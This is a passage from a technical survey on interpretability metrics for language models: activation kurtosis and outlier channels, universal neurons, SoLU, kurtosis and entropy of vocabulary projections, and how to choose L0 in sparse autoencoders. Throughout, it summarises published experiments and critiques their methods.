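| Standard transformer | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| With normalized attention queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

The last three models have outliers of about the same relative size, but their start-token concentrations range from 0.13 to 4.69. A statistic that measured only size would not show this difference. The sparsity penalty limited how much the model wrote to the protected stream, but it made the outlier more persistent.

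Vemula concludes that outliers serve a function, because the model recreates them wherever its output is read. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that size and structure can be separated. The standard model's largest channel was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so the new design seems to have created a start-token outlier rather than recreated one. Vemula also trained each model only once, and the 290-million-parameter models had a worse perplexity than the 160-million-parameter ones (about 56 against 41), which suggests their training was short.

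### Lower kurtosis with newer optimizers

Adam is no longer the only common optimizer for large models. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants are overrepresented, relative to a variant of Adam, among the most capable language models with a disclosed optimizer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a Muon variant. Muon rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix along the matrix's singular directions, rather than one weight at a time. Rotating the residual stream's coordinates rotates Muon's update in the same way. But developers usually still train embeddings and some other parameters with Adam, so using Muon doesn't guarantee a kurtosis near 3.

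In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined the Muon optimizer with a single scale in each normalization layer and a learned projection of the embeddings. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. They report better results under quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits and works badly when a few values are enormous. At 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for one trained with Adam.

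He and colleagues got a similar result with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates learned from the gradients. In a standard transformer with 125 million parameters, SOAP lowered their kurtosis measure from 61 to 5 and the perplexity after 8-bit quantization from 59 to 16. Muon had a smaller effect in fine-tuning in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), where activation kurtosis was lower with Muon than with Adam on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two.

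None of these results shows that a network with lower kurtosis is easier or harder to understand. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon's features hold up better on corrupted inputs and are more useful for new tasks, but did not test whether people can interpret them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that the relative strength of two features depends on the optimizer, even with identical training data. Changing the optimizer may therefore alter what a network learns as well as the coordinates it uses. Kurtosis can't separate these effects, because rotating the coordinates alone also changes it.

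### Neurons that recur across models

Feed-forward neurons differ because each has its own nonlinearity, which gives its axis a special role. The usual statistic for them is lifetime kurtosis, computed for one neuron over many tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared it between ordinary neurons and universal ones, which reappear in models trained from different random starting weights, using five GPT-2 medium models and 100 million tokens of text.

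1. For each neuron in one model, compute the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model, and keep the highest.
2. Repeat this with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, which gives the correlation to expect if individual neurons were not special.
3. Subtract the second value from the first, and average the difference over the four other models. The result is the neuron's excess correlation.
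4. Call the neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the cut-off of 0.5, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The matches were consistent across models, though. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one.

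Gurnee and colleagues compared each universal neuron with the other neurons in its layer. They computed the skew and kurtosis of the pre-activation, which is the weighted sum that enters the nonlinearity. Universal neurons typically had very high skew and kurtosis, while other neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. Universal neurons also had large weights and a large negative input bias, so their pre-activations were usually negative and they fired rarely.

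Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. After inspecting many by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variance a simple label explained. The most common type responded to one particular word or word fragment. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a topic, such as places in Japan. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded mainly to that letter.

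They also measured each neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. The kurtosis of these effects is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Almost all universal neurons in later layers raised the scores of a set of related tokens (such as years), lowered them, or divided the vocabulary into two groups. Neurons that raise scores became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower them dominated at the very end.

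Some neurons with clear roles had little direct effect on any token. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights, but its effects across the vocabulary had the smallest variance of any neuron in the model. Increasing its activation made the final normalization shrink all the scores, so the model's predictions became less confident. Other neurons appeared to switch off an attention head by increasing its attention to the first token.

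The association between kurtosis and universality is useful, but it doesn't make kurtosis a good detector of interpretable neurons. Even if every universal neuron were in the top tenth of its layer by kurtosis, universal neurons would make up only about 13% of that tenth. Gurnee and colleagues did not check how many non-universal high-kurtosis neurons were interpretable. Correlation also gives a lot of weight to extreme values, so two neurons that agree only on a few very strong activations can count as a match, which biases the matching toward high-kurtosis neurons.

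High kurtosis partly reflects rare firing, since an on/off unit active on a small fraction p of inputs has a kurtosis of about 1/p. But a neuron can fire rarely without its pre-activations having high kurtosis. Lowering the bias of a neuron with normally distributed pre-activations by two standard deviations makes it fire on only 2.3% of inputs but leaves the pre-activation kurtosis at 3. If a pre-activation is instead standard normal noise plus a jump of fixed size on 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is about 6.7 for a jump of 5 and 26 for a jump of 10, and it approaches 98 as the jump grows. Pre-activation kurtosis therefore depends on both how rare a signal is and how large it is relative to the noise. It doesn't show whether the 1% of inputs have anything in common.

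Only a small share of neurons are universal, but Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are still useful units for studying a network. They report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and use them to trace how a model computes its outputs.

### Softmax linear units

One can also design a network to have concentrated neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layers with SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), which suppresses small values because the softmax favours the largest ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), while a feature concentrated in one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes.

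SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, but adding a LayerNorm after it restored performance. The researchers then tested whether the neurons were easier to interpret. Without knowing which model a neuron came from, they spent one or two minutes reading passages that strongly activated it and judging whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer model, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary neurons passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons from each version.

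The LayerNorm complicates this result, because it can restore what SoLU suppressed. Take two inputs to a layer of four neurons:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first neuron is about ten times more active on the first input than on the second, but after LayerNorm it is less than twice as active. Someone who looks only at the values before LayerNorm could dismiss the 0.37 as noise, even though later layers receive it at nearly full strength.

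Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a trained model. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples without blinding and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their main interpretability measure because it covered only strong activations.

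LayerNorm can change a neuron's lifetime kurtosis, which is measured over many tokens, because it rescales activations by different amounts on different tokens. It does not change the kurtosis across neurons for a single token, unless the layer also learns separate scales or offsets for each neuron, because it shifts and rescales all of that token's activations together. Lifetime kurtosis is therefore worth computing both before and after normalization.

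### What activation kurtosis is evidence of

High kurtosis in the residual stream strongly suggests that the coordinates are special, but is only weak evidence that they are meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the coordinates are meaningful in 12 language models. For each property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they found the coordinate that correlated best with it and measured the correlation on new examples. They compared the original coordinates with random rotations and with a rotation trained to maximize these correlations.

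The original coordinates beat random ones by only 0.018 to 0.054 on average, depending on the type of property, and the trained rotation did much better than both in every model. The small advantage was probably real, since it appeared in at least 9 of the 12 models for every type of property. A linear readout of these properties also relied on fewer coordinates in the original basis than in random ones. The original coordinates had a similar small advantage in matches between models trained from different starting weights, and this advantage grew during training. So the coordinates have some meaning, but far less than one might expect from the contrast between a kurtosis of several hundred and one of 3.

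One can trace high residual-stream kurtosis to its source by computing it separately for the first token, recomputing it without the few largest channels, and replacing those channels with their averages to see whether their variation matters. High kurtosis with positive skew in a single neuron is a reason to look at the inputs that activate it, including those that activate it only weakly.

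## Kurtosis and entropy of output weights over the vocabulary

Activation statistics describe when a neuron fires. Researchers study its output weights, the vector it adds to the residual stream, to learn what effect it has. The coordinates of that vector mean little on their own, so researchers compare it with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. They then measure how concentrated those scores are.

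### From an output direction to token scores

A language model predicts the next token with an unembedding matrix U, which has one column per token. The dot product of a token's column with the final residual stream is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to that of any other token by about 2.7.

Let w be the output direction of a neuron or of a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Its vocabulary projection is z = wU, where U is the unembedding matrix. A unit with activation a adds aw to the residual stream, so it adds az to the logits if we ignore later layers and the final normalization. Researchers call this approximation the logit lens.

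Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the kurtosis of z, because the columns of U rotate along with w, but the lengths of the token vectors do affect it. Suppose a direction has normally distributed scores over 50,000 tokens, and one token's vector is so long that its score is 30 standard deviations from the mean. That token alone raises the kurtosis from 3 to 18.5. Even if half the token vectors are only twice as long as the rest, a random direction has a kurtosis of about 4.1. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by computing kurtosis from cosine similarities, which don't depend on length. A simple way to check for it is to project random directions through the same unembedding.

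### Promoting, suppressing and dividing

High and low outliers affect kurtosis in the same way, so researchers pair it with skew, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skew is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. The table starts from normally distributed scores over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, and then shifts the scores of one group of tokens.

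| Change to the scores | Standard deviation | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 100 tokens raised by 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| 100 tokens lowered by 10 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 16.7 |
| 2,775 all-capitals tokens raised by 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 17,122 tokens without a leading space raised by 4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Output weights that promote or suppress only a few tokens have high kurtosis, with positive skew if they promote the tokens and negative skew if they suppress them. Weights that split the vocabulary in two have a large standard deviation and a kurtosis below 3. A search for high kurtosis therefore favours small groups of tokens and can miss large groups that are just as easy to describe. For example, the kurtosis of the all-capitals direction would hardly stand out.

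Gurnee and colleagues had used these statistics to sort neurons. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied them to the latents of an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Latents with high kurtosis and a low standard deviation promoted a few specific tokens, and the most extreme ones promoted closing brackets or quotation marks. Latents with low kurtosis and a high standard deviation divided the vocabulary by leading spaces and capital letters. Strongly skewed latents fell between these two types and promoted larger groups of tokens, such as digits or verbs of a particular form. Latents that suppressed tokens had negative skew, but their kurtosis was low, unlike that of the suppressing neurons. Bloom and Lin found no clear boundary between these latents and the ones that divide the vocabulary. They set no thresholds and did not count how many latents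 fit each type.

Their examples show why it helps to look at the whole distribution. The top tokens of latent 89 were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that the latent promoted all-capitals tokens in general. Latent 2896 ranked common boys' names far above girls' names, but it also promoted titles such as "Mr", and the tokens it suppressed most strongly were related to women. Its skew was not negative, so the suppression would not have been visible in the summary statistics.

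### Kurtosis and known concepts

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested whether high vocabulary kurtosis marks neurons with a single meaning. It compared neurons whose concepts were already known with random neurons from the same layers. The known concepts came from *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which calls those neurons' output directions "concept vectors". The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

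This test is partly circular, because Hong and colleagues located the concept vectors through their vocabulary projections, and a concentrated projection is easier to recognize. They also found that removing the vectors removed the associated knowledge, so the vectors do matter to the models. But as with universal neurons, the result doesn't show what most high-kurtosis neurons do. A tenth of Llama-2-7B's feed-forward neurons is about 35,000, and the list of concept vectors covers only hundreds of concepts in two models.

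Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis while OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. Excess kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early in training, so the concentration is learned. Kurtosis ended highest in the middle and final layers. Some of the rise could come from token vectors growing to unequal lengths, which raises the kurtosis of any direction, but this can't explain the differences between layers because all layers share one unembedding.

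### Rotating weights to raise kurtosis

A neuron with low vocabulary kurtosis might be a mixture of several concentrated directions. Avrahamy and colleagues designed a method called ROTATE to separate them using only the model's weights:

1. Rotate the neuron's weight vector w to a new vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the rotation to minimise the loss L = −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w), where K is the excess kurtosis of v's vocabulary projection and λ sets how much kurtosis matters.
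3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and mask the tokens with extreme scores so that the next search can't find them again.
4. Repeat, for a total of 50 channels.

The "rotation" is a reflection, and a single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length. Only the cosine term keeps v close to the neuron, and the kurtosis term can outweigh it. With λ at 0.3, one of the tested values, raising K from 1 to 100 lowers the loss by about 1.2, while turning v at right angles to w adds only 1. The loss also penalizes directions that divide the vocabulary, because log(1 + K) falls without limit as kurtosis approaches 2.

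The main experiment applied ROTATE to the gate weights of 100 random neurons in each of four layers. Gate weights are input weights that control whether a neuron fires. A language model described each channel ROTATE found, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the matching texts. The comparison used the autoencoder latents that aligned best with each neuron's weights, with descriptions written in two ways.

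| Layer | ROTATE | Better autoencoder baseline | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Across both ways of writing the descriptions, the autoencoders scored 0.33 to 0.49 and ROTATE scored 0.46 to 0.71. ROTATE's advantage is consistent, but the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, which is a different task from decomposing single neurons. About half of ROTATE's channels in Gemma still failed. The scores are for input weights, so they are only indirect evidence about output weights.

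In an ablation test on output weights, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's output vector, scaled the vector up, and inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word. They then counted how often the model produced the channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel cut the count by 87–90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average. Part of this drop is expected because subtracting a channel lowers the scores of its own top tokens the most. The comparison with other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate, although its results varied widely between cases. The test doesn't measure what the neuron contributes when the model processes ordinary text.

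A channel's tokens may also rank far from the top of the neuron's own projection. In a sample of 20 gate neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about the same as for randomly chosen tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that ROTATE therefore does more than reorder the neuron's top tokens. But this also means that the neuron's own projection doesn't support the channels, so the case for them depends on the behavioural tests.

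Two other results are reasons not to rely on kurtosis alone. The search often converged on "glitch tokens", which models rarely see in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude the known ones in advance. They also tried FastICA, an established algorithm that looks for directions of high kurtosis. It scored 0.25 on faithfulness, about the same as the random baseline, and 0.18 on matching channels to the texts that activate a neuron, compared with 0.20 for guessing. FastICA measured kurtosis across a selection of token vectors related to the neuron, whereas ROTATE measures it across one direction's scores for the whole vocabulary and penalises moving away from the neuron. The comparison doesn't isolate which of these differences matters, but it does show that not every high-kurtosis direction describes a neuron well.

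### Entropy and 22 other metrics

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared 23 metrics for the token scores of autoencoder latents in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The metrics did not include kurtosis, but several measured concentration, including entropy, the Gini coefficient and top-k mass (the share of the total positive score held by the k highest-scoring tokens). Others measured whether the top tokens resembled each other in spelling, capitalization or meaning.

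Many of the metrics were highly correlated across the latents of one Gemma-2-9B layer. Liu and Deng kept three that overlapped less:

- Levenshtein similarity, which is high if it takes few single-character edits to turn one top-10 token into another, as with "http" and "https";
- the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top 10 tokens;
- top-100 entropy, the entropy of a softmax over the 100 highest scores.

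Even these three metrics had average rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 with one another, so they are far from independent. Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if it passed a cut-off on all three. Each cut-off was the metric's median in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They conclude that the metrics are complementary because dropping any one raised the share of latents that passed. This is weak support, since dropping a requirement can never lower that share.

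Of the three, only entropy measures concentration, and only among the top 100 tokens. A latent that promotes 100 related tokens equally and leaves the other 255,900 unchanged has the maximum top-100 entropy, ln 100 or 4.605, and so does a latent that gives every token the same score. Strong suppression has no effect on the metric, because suppressed tokens are never in the top 100.

Like any softmax entropy, the metric also depends on the size of the scores. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, found that a model's highest logits fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank r, as μ − α ln r. Sorted samples from a normal distribution do too, so a smooth falling curve is not evidence of learning. The slope α is more informative, since it is about 0.2 in an untrained model and 1.4 to 1.7 in trained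 ones. The paper covers whole-model logits, but the same arithmetic applies to any sorted scores. If a latent's top 100 scores follow such a line with a slope of 0.25, their entropy is 4.57. Multiplying every score by ten raises the slope to 2.5 and lowers the entropy to 1.01 without changing the order of the tokens.

Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalization to each output direction, which puts the latents of one model on a similar scale. The entropy cut-offs still differ greatly between models, at 0.61 and 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 2.91 for Llama. For a second projection, which uses the latents' input weights without this normalization, the cut-offs are all about 4.60, almost the maximum. Entropy values therefore can't be compared directly across these models and projections.

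To check their labels, Liu and Deng used Llama-3-70B to judge whether a latent's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched their labels with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), which is about 92% agreement if semantic and non-semantic latents are equally common. The sample left out the difficult cases because it contained only latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three. They also gave the model the tokens without their scores. The high agreement is therefore good evidence that the criteria find coherent token lists, but not that entropy adds anything to the two similarity metrics.

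A coherent list of top tokens also doesn't guarantee that a latent affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an input score, for how well its top tokens match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well they match its effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

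### Does the ablation test favour concentrated latents?

Liu and Deng tested the effect on the output directly. In 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled 100 semantic latents, set each to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured the absolute change in the logit of its top token. As a control, they did the same with a latent that failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and was active at the same position. The median change in each layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls, and the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

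Both changes are measured for the semantic latent's top token, which is the token that latent promotes most but an arbitrary token for the control. If neither latent were concentrated, and both had normally distributed scores with the same spread and the same activation, the highest of Gemma's 256,000 scores would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The control's score for that token would typically be about 0.7 standard deviations from the mean. The direct effect of the "semantic" latent would be nearly seven times as large, and it would win almost every pair. The design would therefore produce a win rate of roughly 88–100% for latents chosen at random.

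The size of the difference is better evidence, since the ratio of the medians ranged from 11 to 228. But the choice of text also favours the semantic latent, because the text is where that latent is most active, while the control only has to be active there at all. Matching the lengths of the decoder vectors doesn't correct for this, because a latent's effect is its activation times its decoder vector. If the semantic latent is typically ten times as active, the two advantages together would produce a ratio of nearly 70 without any difference in concentration.

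Liu and Deng also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the ablation, which covers the whole vocabulary and so doesn't depend on the choice of token. Its median was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic latents and at most 0.005 for controls. This largely resolves the objection about the choice of token, but not the one about activation. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so a tenfold difference in activation could produce a hundredfold difference in divergence.

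Part of the effect follows from how the criteria are defined. After normalization, low top-100 entropy usually means that a few scores are much higher than the rest, and the top score determines a latent's direct effect on its top token. Later layers could have cancelled this direct effect, but the ablation results suggest that they usually don't. Liu and Deng report only absolute changes, so the results don't show whether the latents raised or lowered their top tokens.

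It is unknown how much of this is due to entropy, because the semantic latents and the controls differ on all three criteria. One could find out by comparing latents whose top tokens are equally similar but whose entropies differ. This comparison would match the latents on the product of activation and decoder length, and measure each at its own top token.

### Early layers, tied embeddings and attention

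The share of latents that count as semantic depends heavily on the layer. In the Gemma models, it averages about 25%, but it is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it is close to zero in the early layers and climbs to more than 50% in the last.

An early latent's output passes through many layers before it reaches the unembedding, so its direct effect on the logits may be a small part of what it does. Gemma and Llama differ in the early layers because Gemma has tied embeddings, using the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, while Llama learns two separate sets. An early latent that detects the token "Paris" may well have a direction close to the input vector for "Paris". In a tied model, this is also the output vector for "Paris", so the projection looks concentrated even if the latent doesn't help predict that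 token. In an untied model, the projection of the same latent may look like noise.

For this reason, Liu and Deng also compare each latent's encoder weights with the input embeddings. By this measure, many early latents in Llama are semantic, but almost none are after the first third of the model. In Gemma, the two projections give similar results. Bloom and Lin found the same ambiguity in GPT-2, which, like Gemma, has tied embeddings. One latent seemed to promote girls' names, but it was most active on the later pieces of such names, such as the "ole" in "Carole". Its projection could reflect what it detects, what it predicts, or both.

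Other latents affect the output mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads read from, and this effect doesn't appear in the vocabulary projection at any depth. To find them, Liu and Deng multiplied the latents' output directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer, which determine how much attention one token pays to another. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other latents would receive more than 95% of its attention. On average, 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama met this criterion. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing a control latent in 93–100% of pairs, although the specialists and controls were again not matched on activation.

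In most Gemma layers, latents that failed the token criteria tended to have stronger effects on attention than those that passed. Llama's later layers showed the same pattern, but in its early layers, latents that detected input tokens could have stronger effects. A flat vocabulary projection is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent, especially in the middle of a network.

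## L0 in sparse autoencoders: how many latents should be active

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder must choose its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Researchers have usually treated this as a free choice about how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. Experiments on artificial data now suggest that L0 has a right value, and that an autoencoder trained well below it learns the wrong latents.

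### The sparsity–reconstruction plot

To compare architectures, researchers usually train each one at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against it. Error falls as L0 rises, and researchers prefer the architecture with the lower curve. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used such a plot to show that TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents reconstruct activations better than ReLU ones at the same L0. The practice has spread beyond language models. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) plots error at different values of L0 and recommends such curves for comparing architectures.

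Some plots replace the error with "loss recovered". This score is 100% if a language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0% if it does as badly as with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that even poor reconstructions score well. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and it scored 98.2%. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

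Gao and colleagues also point out that a lower curve isn't always better. An infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible activation vector, which would let it reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) calls the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. A low curve may not even be necessary, because an autoencoder with exactly the right latents can have a higher curve than one with worse latents.

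### A toy model with a known answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made artificial activations from 50 features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions were all at right angles, so there was no superposition to make the task harder. Some features were more common than others, and random correlations determined which tended to occur together. On average 11 features were active at a time, which makes 11 the true L0. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders at three values of L0:

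- At 11, the latents matched the true features.
- At 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.

They then built an autoencoder by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. The trained autoencoder, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower. The trained autoencoders also beat the correct dictionary at other values of L0 below 11, so anyone who relied on the usual plot in that range would reject the correct dictionary.

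A smaller experiment shows which features mix. It had five features, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature was correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each picked up a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation.

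Negative mixing could be common in language models, since most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with latents often works poorly, because the negative of a feature may not represent anything in the model.

### Why mixing lowers the error

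Suppose there are two features, each with strength 1 when active, and the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time. The first feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%.

1. If a latent points exactly along the first feature, its squared error is 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are active, because it misses the second feature completely. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
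2. If the latent tilts towards the second feature, in the direction (0.6, 0.4), the error is 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are active. The average is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15.

This calculation keeps the other latent fixed on the second feature. If that latent could also move, it could point along (1, 1) and represent the combination of the two features. The autoencoder would then reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent at a time, but no latent would represent the second feature by itself.

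Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for autoencoders without biases. If some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. A latent for feature i can tilt towards feature j by a small amount ε. On inputs where the latent is active and feature j is present but left out, this lowers the squared error by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On other inputs, it raises the error only in proportion to ε². With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the decrease is about 0.20 and the increase is 0.01 to 0.02. For a small enough tilt, the decrease always outweighs the increase, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

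The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Feature strengths are never negative, so the theorem predicts positive mixing for any pair of features that occur together, whatever their correlation. In the five-feature experiments, however, negatively correlated features mixed negatively and uncorrelated ones did not mix. This is probably because the trained autoencoders had a bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Each latent then only needs to correct for how much more or less of that feature than average is present when the latent is active.

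If L0 starts too low, raising it later may not fix the latents that have mixed features together. In the model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 training steps and held it there for 5,000 more. An autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. They think the mixed latents are in a local minimum that training can't easily leave, whereas a high L0 creates no comparable pressure to mix. Longer training at 11 might have repaired more latents, but it is safer to start with L0 too high and lower it.

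### Larger artificial data sets

The toy model compares a trained autoencoder with an ideal one that nobody knows how to train. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether the plot is also misleading for real architectures. They generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and a true L0 of 34, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45.

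Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering the true features. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered them best, despite poor reconstruction. When the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse, which suggests that it was fitting the overlaps.

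No architecture did very well at any L0. At higher L0, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features (higher recall) but were active more often when those features were absent (lower precision). The best F1 score, which combines the two, was about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the most common features averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect those features was available.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct its inputs well when its L0 is far too high. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), autoencoders trained on 256 artificial features had almost the lowest possible reconstruction error, but recovered fewer than 4% of the features. Their latents were active about ten times as often as the true features. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised recovery only from 0.1% to 3.6%, but no change to the sparsity penalty helped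 as much.

### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. They measure decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. If two latents represent unrelated features but each also contains some of a third, their directions overlap. For example, if each has a cosine of 0.3 with the third feature and they share nothing else, their cosine with each other is 0.3², or 0.09. To find the right L0, one trains autoencoders at many L0 values and picks the one with the lowest similarity.

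In the toy model, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it stayed lowest near 11 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on the width of the dictionary as well as on the network.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Llama's similarity curve had a clear minimum, like the toy model's. In layer 5 of Gemma, the similarity fell steeply until L0 reached about 200, then stayed almost flat, with its minimum somewhere beyond the bend. In both models, the bend near 200 coincided with the best results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, and the bend again matched the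 probing peak. They estimated that the right L0 for that layer was 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

The agreement with probing is the best evidence so far that a real network has a right L0, because probing depends on labelled text while the similarity uses only the decoder's weights. The agreement is only approximate, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso located the bend by eye. They recommend the statistic for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low rather than for finding an exact optimum.

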